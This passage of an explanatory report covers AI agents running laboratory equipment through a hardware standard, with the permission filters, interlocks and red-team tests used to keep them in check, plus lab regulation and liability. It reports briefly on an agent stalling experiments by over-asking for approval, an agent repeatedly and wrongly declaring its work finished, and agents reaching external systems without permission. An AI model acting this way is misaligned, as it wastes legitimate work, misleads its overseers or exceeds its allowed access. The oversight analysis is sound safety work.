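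Laboratories already had standards such as SiLA 2, which dates from 2018 and gives instruments and control software a common way to communicate. According to *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the MHS preview by the technology company noze, the main difference is that an MHS device description is written for a language model and includes physical constraints and safety limits. A programmer who connects a robotic arm through SiLA 2 can read the manual and allow for the arm's weight in the code, but an agent that has never used the arm needs that information in a form it can find.

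### Choosing each step or writing a script

An agent using MHS can choose each command after seeing the result of the last one. In Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. After working out how to align the laser, Claude wrote a script that ran the whole alignment as a single command, with no further decisions by the model.

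This choice affects what people can oversee. An engineer can read a script before it runs, test it hundreds of times and keep the approved version. If the agent chooses each step as it goes, there is no complete plan to approve, so the engineer has to approve every step or set limits and watch. A script also responds the same way each time it gets the same readings, which a language model may not. But a script can handle only the situations its author prepared it for.

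QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, used an agent to write a script for a difficult repair. Its computers control atoms with lasers that must stay at exact frequencies. Vibration or a change in temperature can knock a laser off its frequency, which breaks the *lock* and stops the machine. An expert needs five to ten minutes to restore the lock, and has sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night to do it. The laser can also appear locked at the wrong frequency, so a recovery has to end with a check against an independent wavelength reference.

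QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude control of about $700,000 of equipment on a test bench, within safety limits that people had set. The agent proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the results and revised the method, often overnight. QuEra's engineers chose the goals, reviewed each step and decided what would count as proof. A laser specialist stopped the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong.

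QuEra then tested the finished controller on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without telling it what had gone wrong. The controller restored the lock in 695 of the 700 tests (99.3%), usually within seconds, though the hardest faults took 10 to 14 seconds. According to noze, an earlier script by QuEra's engineers worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test bench. The controller never reported success when the laser was at the wrong frequency. This matters more than the exact success rate, because an engineer can respond to a failure only if they know about it.

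Engineers caused those 700 faults deliberately. The laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the project, and the controller recovered it every time. These unplanned faults are probably more like those in a working machine, but 43 successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. As of August 2026, the controller had not yet moved from the test bench to QuEra's live machines.

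The controller is an ordinary script that engineers can read, and it runs without an AI model. QuEra also used Claude to tune the twelve settings that keep the laser steady, and the agent still takes part in each run of that task. The same laser can therefore need two kinds of oversight: careful review of the recovery script before use, and limits and monitoring for the tuning agent.

The agent was sometimes too cautious. According to noze, it often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments waited all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. That is reasonable for a laser on a test bench, where a delay only wastes time, but a protein sample might spoil by morning.

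The underlying problem is that the agent was deciding which actions needed approval. If people list those actions beforehand, the agent can take harmless actions without stopping, but must stop before dangerous ones even when it considers them safe. QuEra's *Teaching AI Helpers the House Rules* describes a similar approach for the company's software, with written rules stored next to the code on what needs human approval, and stricter rules for code closer to the hardware. However, a written rule protects equipment only if the agent follows it or something else enforces it.

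### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate the BCA assay. According to noze, Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and a thicker solution of the protein albumin. It settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the albumin solution. Genentech's automation experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

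Claude did much worse with foam. Protein solutions bubble easily, and the bubbles change how much liquid the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distort the final light measurement. Claude treated the resulting errors as a software fault. It retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the cause was physical and tell the agent to move to a clean well and mix less. It did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

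Retrying with new settings is a sensible response to many software errors, and the robot could presumably carry out each retry safely. A technician at the bench would probably have seen the foam, but an agent that receives only an error code has to infer it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. A camera might help, but only if the agent recognises that the foam explains the error.

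Anthropic and its partners report all these results themselves, and they have an interest in the standard's success. Their accounts are more credible because they include embarrassing failures. But when noze checked on 29 August 2026, Anthropic had not published the specification, a written security model or tests of whether a driver follows the standard, so outside researchers could not check how reliably the drivers enforce their limits. The most direct evidence is a very small Carnegie Mellon trial, also from a partner, in which the system blocked all six deliberately created faults before any device moved. Anthropic plans to publish its safety findings when it makes the standard open source.

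### Layers of protection

A command can be perfectly valid as code and still cause a fire. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "syntax-to-safety gap". It recommends several layers of protection, so that a mistake has to get past all of them before it does harm. The biologist's heater might have the following layers:

| Layer | What it does | What it would miss |
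|---|---|---|
| Interlock | A thermal switch cuts the power at 90 °C, whatever the command | Any harmful temperature below 90 °C |
| Limit enforced by the device or driver | The driver rejects settings above 70 °C | A setting of 60 °C when the assay needs 37 °C |
| Check of the plan before it runs | A simulation shows the robotic arm hitting a closed lid | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as a plate in the wrong place |
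| Human authorisation | A technician approves any step that uses a flammable solvent | Mistakes the technician overlooks |
| Emergency stop | A person or sensor halts the equipment | Damage before anyone presses the button |

Several layers work much better than one if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous commands and their failures are unrelated, only one dangerous command in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the driver and the simulation both take their limit from the same reference file, and someone types 700 instead of 70 in it, both will accept a setting of 200 °C. The thermal switch would still cut the power at 90 °C because it doesn't use the file. This is the main reason to keep physical interlocks even when the software checks are good.

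A fixed maximum may also act too late. A heater running at full power at 79 °C can overshoot 80 °C even if someone turns it off in time. *Safe-SDL* proposes using a *control barrier function*, a rule that restricts an action more tightly as the equipment gets closer to a limit. For a heater that must stay below 80 °C, the rule could be

rate of heating ≤ *γ* × (80 − *T*)

where *T* is the current temperature and *γ* is a number that engineers choose. If *γ* is 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm by up to 3 °C a minute when it is at 50 °C, but by only 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C. If the agent asks for 2 °C a minute, the controller allows this at 50 °C and reduces it to 0.5 °C at 75 °C. In general, it chooses the safe action closest to the one the agent asked for.

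The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the heater behaves, and *Safe-SDL* is mostly a theoretical framework. The controller may also change the experiment, because a sample that warms at a quarter of the planned rate may react differently. The audit trail should therefore record both the agent's command and what the heater did.

An emergency stop that switches everything off isn't always safe. If a stirrer stops during a reaction that gives off heat, part of the mixture may overheat. A laboratory has to decide beforehand what each device should do in an emergency, and a cooling system may need to keep running.

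Like Zabolotnii and colleagues' proposal for clinical software, *Safe-SDL* would expand autonomy in stages, typically after hundreds of successful runs. Hundreds of runs may not be enough for serious hazards. After 300 runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a laboratory doing 10,000 runs a year would have about 100 incidents.

### Permission for each operation

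*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which an agent needs permission for each operation. The researchers, physicists at Duke University and the University of Maryland, trap ions (electrically charged atoms) with electric fields and control them with lasers. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes its own control code but can't send it directly to the equipment. Each command has to pass through a filter, which forwards it only with an authorisation token valid for that exact command.

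The filter can issue a token automatically. It scans the agent's script for forbidden kinds of code, then runs the script in a simulator that lists every operation the real devices would perform. It compares each setting, such as a voltage or a laser control frequency, with the limits the operators set for that device. If any setting is outside its limits, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device that has no set limits, a person has to decide.

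Some operations always need a person's approval, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, which would lose all of them. A person can approve one use or several and withdraw the permission later. The agent can't use the most hazardous equipment at all. The filter rejects any command to the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms. Leaving a device unconnected is the simplest protection in the system and probably the most reliable.

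The team tested the filter with 1,932 scripts, including 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all 631. Approving legitimate work matters because people tend to work around a safeguard that keeps blocking it, much as doctors dismiss alerts that are usually false. The calibration scripts covered familiar work, and the filter might reject more scripts for unusual experiments.

The team used many of the other scripts to try to get past the filter. It blocked every direct attempt to exceed a limit set by the operators. The tests also found gaps: the scan can't recognise every disguised form of forbidden code, the simulator doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices, and one route let files run without review. Wang and colleagues designed the filter for an agent that makes honest mistakes, and they don't claim that it would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's *Improving our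 alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that agents under test in 2026 reached external computer systems without permission, so laboratories should not assume that an agent will stay within unenforced limits.

The simulator also can't predict what an experiment will measure, which is a weakness for self-driving laboratories. It assumes that the light detector always counts zero, so if a script takes one action after a count of zero and another after a higher count, the simulator checks only the first. Checking every path quickly becomes impractical, since a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has more than a million. The filter tries to reject scripts that choose between actions based on measurements made during a run. The agent can still respond to results, but it has to finish the run, look at the data and submit a new script.

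People also have to keep the limits up to date. The filter stores its approvals so that it doesn't have to simulate the same script again. If operators lower a voltage limit on Tuesday, a script approved on Monday can still run at the higher voltage they previously allowed, which the laboratory no longer considers safe, until somebody cancels the stored approval.

Within these restrictions, the agent wrote code for five stages of calibration and needed scientific advice on only one. It then worked on magnetic interference from mains electricity, which was spoiling a signal from the ions after about 0.18 milliseconds. With the agent's correction, the signal lasted about 1.5 milliseconds, though the researchers had to redirect the agent repeatedly.

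These experiments with ions took place only at Duke. The Maryland test used the real control equipment without ions, so it shows that the filter can work with a second laboratory's equipment, not that the agent can run experiments there. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by QLab, the Maryland laboratory, nevertheless describes the tests at both sites as live trapped-ion experiments.

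### Safe for the machine, bad for the sample

The filter at Duke checks that a script won't damage the equipment, but Wang and colleagues say it doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense. The agent could therefore make scientific mistakes without breaking a hardware limit. When it worked on the magnetic interference, it kept adjusting two settings after this had stopped helping and repeatedly declared that it had finished. It also analysed some of the data in a way that would have overestimated how long the signal lasted, but a researcher noticed.

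The agent had the knowledge to avoid these mistakes, since the model answered the same scientific questions correctly when the team later asked them separately. Wang and colleagues think the long record of earlier attempts kept it using the same approach. If they are right, a laboratory could have a fresh copy of the model review the work at intervals. But they base this explanation on one project, and a fresh copy might still miss a problem that nobody asks it about.

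Equipment limits can't prevent such mistakes because the limits are based on what a device can withstand. The biologist's heater works safely at 60 °C, but the purple colour that indicates protein in a BCA assay is stronger at higher temperatures. If the agent warms the samples to 60 °C and the solutions of known concentration to 37 °C, the samples will seem to contain more protein than they do. The results look normal, so the biologist may base her next experiment on them.

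Allowing only 36 to 38 °C whenever the agent runs this assay could help. This stricter limit would have to apply to the assay rather than the heater, because another experiment might need 60 °C. Somebody who understands the science would have to write such limits for each protocol. Many would also involve more than one device, such as a limit on the time between adding a reagent and reading the plate.

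### An agent that checks its own protocol

Software can also look for scientific mistakes before an experiment starts. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. A chemist describes an experiment in plain language, and a group of agents works out the quantities, arranges the vials and writes the steps for a liquid-handling robot. Another agent then checks the protocol before ordinary code converts it into instructions for the robot.

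The team tried two kinds of check. In a *guided* check, the agent answers specific questions, such as whether the units are right and whether each chemical goes to the correct plate. In an *unguided* check, it reviews the whole protocol for any mistake, up to five times.

To measure the results, the team wrote correct procedures for five experiments and compared AutoLabs' protocols with them. One measure, the F1 score, combines the share of the agent's steps that belong in the procedure (precision) with the share of necessary steps that it included (recall):

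F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct procedure has 10 steps and the agent writes 12, nine of which match, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is about 0.82. The other measure is the typical error in chemical amounts, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest correct amounts. If those amounts range from 0 to 1,000 microlitres, a score of 0.03 means a typical error of about 30 microlitres.

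The team tested 20 versions of the system, ten times on each experiment. The best version for chemical amounts had an average error of about 0.03, and the best for steps had an average F1 of about 0.87. Both used guided checks. Unguided checks were particularly good at finding wrong amounts. Versions that used them had errors 37% smaller than the basic version's in one set-up and more than 50% smaller in the others.

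The checks may not account for all of this gain. The versions with unguided checks also had calculation tools. A model built for step-by-step reasoning did the checking even when a weaker model had written the protocol, and in those cases part of the gain probably came from using a better model. The models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes to begin with.

In one of the experiments, the weaker models made a mistake that a limit on the robot would miss, because the robot can safely dispense both the right volume and the wrong one. The chemist wanted small amounts of ethylene carbonate in a battery solution and said that the robot would dispense it from a stock containing 1% of the chemical. These models treated the stock as if it were pure. A 500-microlitre vial with 0.4% ethylene carbonate needs 200 microlitres of the stock, but a model making this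 mistake would add two microlitres, and the vial would contain a hundredth of the intended amount.

Self-checking can find such a mistake, but it is less dependable than the filter at Duke, which always gives the same answer for the same script and limits. A model may miss an error in its own work, and a second model checking it may make the same error. Some of the reasoning models in AutoLabs split the addition of water into unnecessary steps despite explicit instructions, even after checks meant to prevent this. The two methods work best together, with fixed limits protecting the equipment and a model checking the chemistry.

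Panapitiya and colleagues also tested AutoLabs with human help. When three data scientists and software engineers with little knowledge of chemistry answered the system's questions, its protocols for the simpler experiments were less accurate than when it used its own judgement. An expert in laboratory automation improved most of the protocols but missed several errors, including a missing command to stir, and caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates.

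The study had only one expert, so it can't show how often specialists miss such errors. But it fits the medical evidence that reviewers attend to some mistakes more than others. The expert concentrated on the chemicals and overlooked routine settings, which are easy for software to check. A laboratory could have software confirm that every plate has a cap and a stirring speed, and have the chemist judge whether the concentrations make sense.

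The scores are also based only on written procedures, not on the contents of real vials. A sample can foam even when the protocol is perfect, as it did at Genentech, so the laboratory has to check the result as well. The biologist could add to her plate a ninth sample whose protein content she knows but hasn't given to the agent. If the agent's answer for that sample is 20% too high, she should distrust the whole plate, whether the cause was the heater, the dilution or the analysis. This test could still miss a bubble in a single well, so she should also measure each sample twice and repeat any pair of measurements that disagree.

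## Who answers for an experiment or a test result that an agent produced?

In a 2026 trial at Carnegie Mellon University, an AI agent decided by itself whether to throw a plate away and run another when a sample came out wrong, a decision that a biologist would otherwise have to make.

### Two trials of the same interface

The Carnegie Mellon team used the Model Hardware Standard to connect an agent to a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to produce a *dose-response curve*, which shows how a response changes as the concentration of a substance rises. The team used a coloured dye in place of a drug. The robot diluted the dye in steps, starting from 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the plate reader measured each dilution.

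*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the Model Hardware Standard trials, discusses an agent that changed an experiment after a poor result. The signal levelled off at the highest concentrations, so the curve fitted the measurements badly, with an R² (the share of the variation in the measurements that the curve accounts for) below 0.9. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration on a fresh one and accepted the second curve. According to the essay, the team's report states that there was no human input at any point. The team had designed the workflow this way, so the agent did not exceed its authority, and the essay accepts that an expert would probably have made the same change.

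According to noze, the six faults that the system blocked in the team's safety test were all equipment problems, such as a rotated plate, a disconnected camera or an active emergency stop. The test could not show whether the agent would stop before making a scientific change that nobody wanted.

At the University of Washington, doctoral student Zihao Song used the same standard for qPCR, a reaction that copies a DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling. An agent monitors the signal as it rises with the number of copies. When it detects the target pattern, it prompts the researcher to decide whether to stop. If the researcher approves, the agent halts the reaction and cools the instrument to 4 °C. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the agent "halts the procedure at the right moment", which leaves out the researcher's decision. A hospital or university that read only the announcement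 could easily think that the two laboratories had given their agents the same freedom.

### Three permissions

A scientist who lets a colleague use her plate reader has not given him permission to use up her samples or redesign her study. The essay makes a similar distinction for agents. It helps to separate three permissions: to operate an instrument, to use up material and to change the experiment. The Carnegie Mellon agent had all three. In Washington, the agent could operate the instrument, but the researcher still decided when the reaction should end.

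**Operating the instrument** means sending commands within the device's limits. At the Janelia Research Campus, the limits prevent an agent from setting the laser power high enough to bleach a sample. But a limit on each command doesn't necessarily limit the total. Hundreds of exposures at a permitted power could still bleach the sample, even if the software labels each one a harmless "read".

An agent that repeats tests can use up material, which matters more with a tumour biopsy than with dye. Suppose a biopsy yields one millilitre of extract and each plate needs 200 microlitres. The laboratory can run five plates, so an agent that rejects the first four has one left. Repeats also cost money. Song estimates that testing one designed protein at the bench costs about $100 and takes a week of labour, so an agent that repeated 50 tests would spend about $5,000. A laboratory can limit the material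 and money used by capping the samples, plates and repeats for each run.

Changing an experiment can alter what its results mean. The Carnegie Mellon agent had a physical reason to lower the concentration, because the signal had saturated. An agent that repeats a test until the curve looks good is more worrying. If a worthless assay produces an acceptable curve 20% of the time by chance, the probability of at least one acceptable curve in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Anyone who saw only the accepted plate would think the assay worked.

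A laboratory could let an agent make a useful change to an experiment without letting it make dangerous ones. For example, it might permit the agent to halve the top concentration once if the highest readings have levelled off, as long as the agent keeps the data from both plates. Any other change would need a scientist's approval. This applies bounded autonomy to the experiment as well as the equipment, and the essay recommends something close to it.

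Somebody has to foresee which changes matter, and that is difficult. The company Tetsuwan Scientific ran 9,143 automated dispenses to study how precisely a robot pipettes, and found that roughly a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. The effect was well known, but its size surprised the team, and a rule about concentrations would not have caught it.

Asking a scientist every time would avoid some of these problems, but it could also bring back the kind of work laboratories want to automate, such as the 4 a.m. plate changes Song described. The Washington arrangement also needs a rule for when the researcher is asleep, since the reaction will continue until something stops it. AutoLabs instead puts human review before the protocol runs, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*. This gives the scientist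 authority over the plan, but she still has to decide what the software may do if the plan starts to fail.

The people who gave a research agent its permissions have to answer for how it used them. Medical journals generally refuse to list an AI system as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. US rules on federally funded health research count omitting data as falsification if the omission makes the record misrepresent the research. A finding of misconduct requires that somebody acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and honest error is excluded. A scientist who published a curve that an agent produced, without asking how many plates it had discarded, might be reckless. This is an inference from the rules, and much would depend on what she knew about the agent.

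### When the result goes to a patient

The rules are stricter when a laboratory's results guide a patient's treatment. In the United States, regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) cover laboratories that test human samples for diagnosis or treatment, but exempt research laboratories that don't report results for individual patients' care. A research group that began sending an agent's measurements to patients' doctors would lose the exemption.

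Diagnostic laboratories already release many results that nobody has looked at individually. They use *autoverification*, in which software compares each result with preset rules and releases it if it passes. A simple set of rules for blood potassium might require the following:

- The analyser has passed its quality checks.
- The sample shows no sign of burst red blood cells, which leak potassium.
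- The result is between 3.0 and 6.0 millimoles per litre.
- It differs from the patient's previous result by no more than 1.0.

If a patient's earlier result was 4.1, a rule might send a new result of 4.3 straight to the chart but hold a 5.6 for a technologist, because the patient's kidneys may be failing or someone may have mixed up two tubes. Real rules have this form. Results that go straight to the chart don't need individual approval because someone has already approved the rules.

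Under CLIA, the *laboratory director*, the qualified person in charge of the laboratory, is responsible for much of that approval. She must approve, sign and date the laboratory's procedures and any changes to them before staff use them. She must also ensure that test methods are accurate enough for patient care, that quality control works and that staff are competent. She has to state in writing which tests each person may perform and whether a supervisor must review the results before release. She can delegate many of these tasks but remains responsible for ensuring they are done properly.

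ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, similarly lets a director delegate duties while keeping ultimate responsibility. Many countries base accreditation on it, and some make accreditation compulsory. Its 2022 edition requires laboratories that release results automatically to specify and approve the criteria for doing so, validate them before use, review them regularly and check them again after relevant changes. Staff responsible for releasing results must understand the criteria, and the laboratory must be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

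These rules fit software that behaves predictably. *From automation to agentic artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a 2025 paper by Gruson, Gouget and colleagues for a division of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine, describes a more ambitious system. Its hypothetical agent handles a test for troponin, a protein that rises when the heart is damaged. The agent would look up the patient's earlier results, check the state of the instrument, consult the laboratory's procedures and route the sample. It would then validate the result, write a report with recommendations for follow-up and send unusual findings to staff.

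This could help a patient with chest pain who is waiting for a result at night. But the article is an opinion piece and doesn't test such an agent. It acknowledges that an agent's decisions are harder to trace than those of a fixed program, and calls for audit logs, human supervision and tools that explain the model. It places ultimate responsibility on the professional who oversees the agent.

### Can a director approve an agent in advance?

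Neither CLIA nor ISO 15189 makes clear whether a director's approval of fixed rules can extend to an agent that chooses its steps as it runs. The better reading is that it doesn't extend automatically. A director who approves the potassium rules knows that a result of 5.6 after a 4.1 will always be held. She doesn't have that assurance with an agent that releases results it considers plausible. It might hold the result on Monday and release the same one on Tuesday because it consulted different parts of the record.

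An agent is also harder to validate than a fixed rule. A laboratory can test a fixed rule just above and just below each limit and then rely on it between those points. It has to test an agent on many cases, including rare ones, and good average performance doesn't show that the agent handles the rare cases well. A new version of the model could change how the agent behaves on any case, so the director should require fresh validation before the laboratory uses it. That will be difficult if the vendor updates the model without notice.

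Predictability can't be the only requirement for releasing results, because directors let human technologists release them even though they don't behave identically every day either. But CLIA sets qualifications for the people who test samples and requires laboratories to assess their competence. It has no equivalent qualification for an agent, so a director who treated an agent as another technologist would have to devise a qualifying test for it.

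A more cautious arrangement would let only the fixed rules release results automatically. The agent could collect a patient's history, suggest why a result is odd and hold a result that the rules would have released, but it couldn't release one that the rules had held. Most of its mistakes would then cause delay or extra work for the technologist. The laboratory could measure how often the agent's holds were useful before giving it more authority.

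Even this arrangement can fail if the agent supplies the wrong information to the rules. Suppose it searches for the potassium patient's previous result and finds 5.2, which belongs to another patient with the same name. The new result of 5.6 differs by only 0.4, so the rule releases it. The rule worked as the director approved it, but a patient with a dangerous rise in potassium may go home. The laboratory should therefore have ordinary software retrieve the previous result by patient number. It should also prevent the agent from repeating a test just to get a result that passes.

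If a false result harmed the patient, the director could not satisfy the regulator by explaining that the agent had released it. The US government can suspend or revoke a laboratory's CLIA certificate, and revocation generally bars the owner and the director from running another laboratory for two years. Negligence and product law would separately determine how much compensation the patient could recover, and from whom. It seems unfair to make the director answer for software the hospital forces her to accept, so she should be able to refuse an agent she can't validate, and to switch off any agent in use without asking the people who bought it.

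### An accident with a valid command

Suppose a university laboratory has a robotic arm that moves samples between a freezer and a plate reader. An *integrator*, a firm that connects equipment from different manufacturers, installed the arm and wrote its driver. The principal investigator, who leads the laboratory, has allowed an agent to use the arm overnight without approval.

A technician reaches past the open guard of a robot arm to remove a cracked plate. The agent decides that a sample should go back into the freezer and commands the arm to move. The command is valid and the speed is within the arm's limit, but the arm's driver software has no information about where people are, and nobody fitted a switch to stop the arm when the guard is open. The arm breaks two of the technician's fingers and knocks over a tube containing the last serum from a patient who has since died.

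No court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI agent causes this kind of accident with laboratory equipment. The law on employers' and manufacturers' duties is settled for ordinary machines. Applying it to an agent's decision requires inference, and some inferences are much more reliable than others.

**The university** is most exposed to liability under workplace-safety law. US federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and a separate rule requires guards against dangerous moving parts. Federal inspectors don't cover state universities, although many states have equivalent schemes. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect staff and others affected by their work, such as students, so far as is reasonably practicable. These duties concern the hazard,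 so it should not matter whether a person, a timer or an agent started the arm.

The technician's right to compensation varies more. In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays medical costs and part of an employee's lost wages without proof of fault, but the employee normally can't sue the employer. A doctoral student who isn't an employee may not be covered. In Britain, the technician could sue the university for negligence. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, the university may also have to pay when a defect in equipment it provided was somebody else's fault. Courts have read "equipment" broadly but haven't settled whether it includes an agent or a separate driver.

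**The principal investigator** can face charges over safety breaches in the laboratory, although the employer usually pays the penalties under US federal workplace-safety law. After a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles died from a chemical fire in 2009, prosecutors charged both the university's governing board and the professor who led the laboratory with breaking state safety law. Both reached agreements with the prosecutors, so no trial decided whether they had broken it. In Britain, prosecutors can charge an employee who fails to take reasonable care of anyone affected by what she does at work.

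A principal investigator should therefore worry most about the permissions she gave the agent. If she let it move the arm at any hour and knew that people reached into the arm's working area, she contributed directly to the accident. If the university's safety office had approved the arrangement and told her the guard was adequate, she would have a much better defence. US laboratories that use hazardous chemicals already need a written plan stating which operations require prior approval. That plan would be a sensible place to list what an agent may start by itself.

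**The maker of the arm and the integrator** have different duties under European machinery law. A robotic arm sold without a particular use is normally *partly completed machinery*, and its maker must supply assembly instructions. The integrator, which turns the arm into a working system, counts as the manufacturer of the finished machine and must assess the risks, fit suitable guards and declare that the machine complies with the law. The missing switch in this accident is therefore most likely the integrator's fault. If the maker had supplied a switch that failed, the maker would bear more of the blame.

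A laboratory that connects the robotic arm on its own may take on the integrator's duties. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote its drivers and the software that coordinated the devices in about eight hours. In Europe, a group that did the same could become the legal manufacturer of a machine without realizing it. The law exempts machinery specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, but a commercial arm used every night for years would probably not qualify.

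A new EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. It covers software that performs a safety function and treats anyone who makes a *substantial modification* to a machine as its manufacturer. A change, including a digital one, qualifies only if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of further protective measures. Whether connecting an agent to a robot arm qualifies is an open question. It is less likely to qualify if the maker designed the arm for agents, and more likely if the arm previously moved only when someone pressed a button. Universal Robots may design its arms for agents, since Anthropic lists it among the companies planning to support the standard.

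The United States has no general equivalent of this certification, and makers and integrators mostly follow voluntary standards. But workers' compensation usually bars claims only against the employer and fellow employees, so the technician could still sue the maker and the integrator for negligence or a defective product. The technician may well have a better claim against them than against the university, even if the university was more careless.

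**The developer of the model** has the least certain position. It didn't choose the arm, install it or decide when people could reach inside. The command was also valid, so the technician would have to argue that a reasonably safe agent would have checked for people or asked before moving it. The developer could reply that no agent can detect a person if nobody gives it a sensor, which is a good argument on these facts.

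The developer's position would be weaker if the laboratory had told the agent to ask before every movement after 5 a.m. and the agent had ignored the instruction. If the agent was Claude, Anthropic could cite its warning about Claude's physical reasoning to argue that the laboratory should have supervised the agent, but the warning would also make it harder for Anthropic to claim that such an accident was unforeseeable. A court would have to weigh both points, and nobody can confidently predict the result.

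### Who pays in the end?

A contract can shift the cost of the technician's claim to the university, even though she couldn't sue it directly. Suppose a US court orders the integrator to pay her $500,000. If the university promised in its contract to *indemnify* the integrator, meaning to repay it for such claims, the university may have to cover that amount. Many states enforce clear promises of this kind. A university that relies on workers' compensation to limit its costs should therefore read the indemnity clauses before it connects an agent.

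A cap on damages in the contract between the university and the developer normally binds only those two parties, so it doesn't reduce the technician's claim. English law also prevents a business from excluding liability for injury or death caused by its negligence.

The university probably can't use the EU's new Product Liability Directive to recover the loss of the serum, because the directive compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contracts or prove negligence. Suppliers often exclude liability for lost data and lost research. The tube of serum may also have no market value, even if it was the only evidence for a three-year study.

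Courts have put a high value on irreplaceable samples that mattered to identifiable people. In 2018, a storage tank failed at a San Francisco fertility clinic, destroying or damaging frozen eggs and embryos. In 2021, a federal jury awarded five patients almost $15 million. It put 90% of the responsibility on the tank's maker, which had failed to recall a faulty controller, and 10% on the clinic. This is the closest precedent for the spilled serum, but not a very close one, because the tank's controller malfunctioned, while the arm did what the agent told it to do. A jury could divide the blame very differently if the main mistake was letting an agent move the arm at all.

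### What the record has to contain

Each party's position depends on facts that may be hard to recover a year later. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* recommends preserving the approved design, what was actually done, sample identities, calibration, software versions, failures, approvals and changes to the analysis. For the accident and the potassium result, the laboratory would need at least the following:

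| What to keep | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The approved protocol, the agent's permissions and the name of whoever granted them | Whether the agent had authority to act |
| Versions of the model, driver, instructions and limits in use | Whose software was running, and whether somebody had changed it |
| What the agent received, each command it sent and each command the system blocked | What the agent could have known and what it tried to do |
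| The instrument's own log, sensor readings and calibration | What the equipment did |
| Sample identity, ownership and the amount used | What was lost, and whose it was |
| All repeated tests and discarded plates, with the data and reasons | Whether the agent kept only convenient results |
| Approvals, manual steps, alarms and disabled safeguards | What people did or failed to do |

As the essay points out, a transcript of the agent's conversation doesn't establish what the instruments physically did. The agent may write that it moved a tube when the arm missed it. The instrument's log could expose the mistake, but only if its clock agrees with the other clocks. If the guard opened at 6:02:11 and the agent sent its command at 6:02:14, the agent acted while the guard was open. But if the clock recording the command were five seconds slow, the command would appear to come first, which could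 shift the blame to the technician.

A record of an "autonomous" experiment can easily omit what people did. When a camera at Tetsuwan detected bubbles in a tube, the system sent messages asking an operator to carry the plate to a centrifuge and back. According to the essay, Anthropic's account described the agent finding the centrifuge and sending it commands, but didn't mention the operator. If the plate had come back in the wrong position, an investigator would need to know that somebody had carried it.

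Even published numbers can be hard to check. Tetsuwan reported that its improved model of pipetting beat the manufacturer's specification in 33 of 45 tests, while Anthropic reported 31 of 45 and a smaller p-value, 0.001. By the essay's calculation, 31 wins would give a p-value of about 0.016. There may be an innocent explanation, and both accounts agree that predictions improved by about 12%, but a reader needs the original data to find out which count is right.

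The laboratory also has to keep these records long enough. CLIA requires it to keep most test records for at least two years, and an injured person in England usually has three years to start a claim. The new EU machinery rules will require certain software safety systems to keep data about their safety decisions for one year, which could be too short for either dispute. After an accident, the laboratory should immediately stop any automatic deletion.

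Some of the evidence may be held outside the laboratory. The model developer might have the agent's inputs, the integrator might have the driver's log, and the robotic arm's maker might have a record of its movements. Each could have a financial reason not to share its records. The laboratory should secure access to all three in its contracts before the agent's first run, because it will have much less bargaining power once a lawsuit has begun.

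## What do agent orchestrators and auditors do?

Access to three companies' logs is of little use unless somebody reads them, preferably before a lawsuit. Hospitals and laboratories have started hiring people to do this and to run agents from day to day. Their job titles vary, but the tasks fall into two groups. An *orchestrator* assigns agents their work, sets their limits, handles the cases they refer to a person, and stops them when something goes wrong. An *auditor* samples completed work, tests the system, investigates incidents, and reports to someone other than the person who runs it.

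### A morning's work

Suppose a hospital's agents take 2,000 actions a day, such as renewing prescriptions and arranging follow-up after blood tests. The orchestrator, a nurse, lets the follow-up agent book appointments and repeat tests but requires it to refer any potassium result above 5.5 mmol/L to her.

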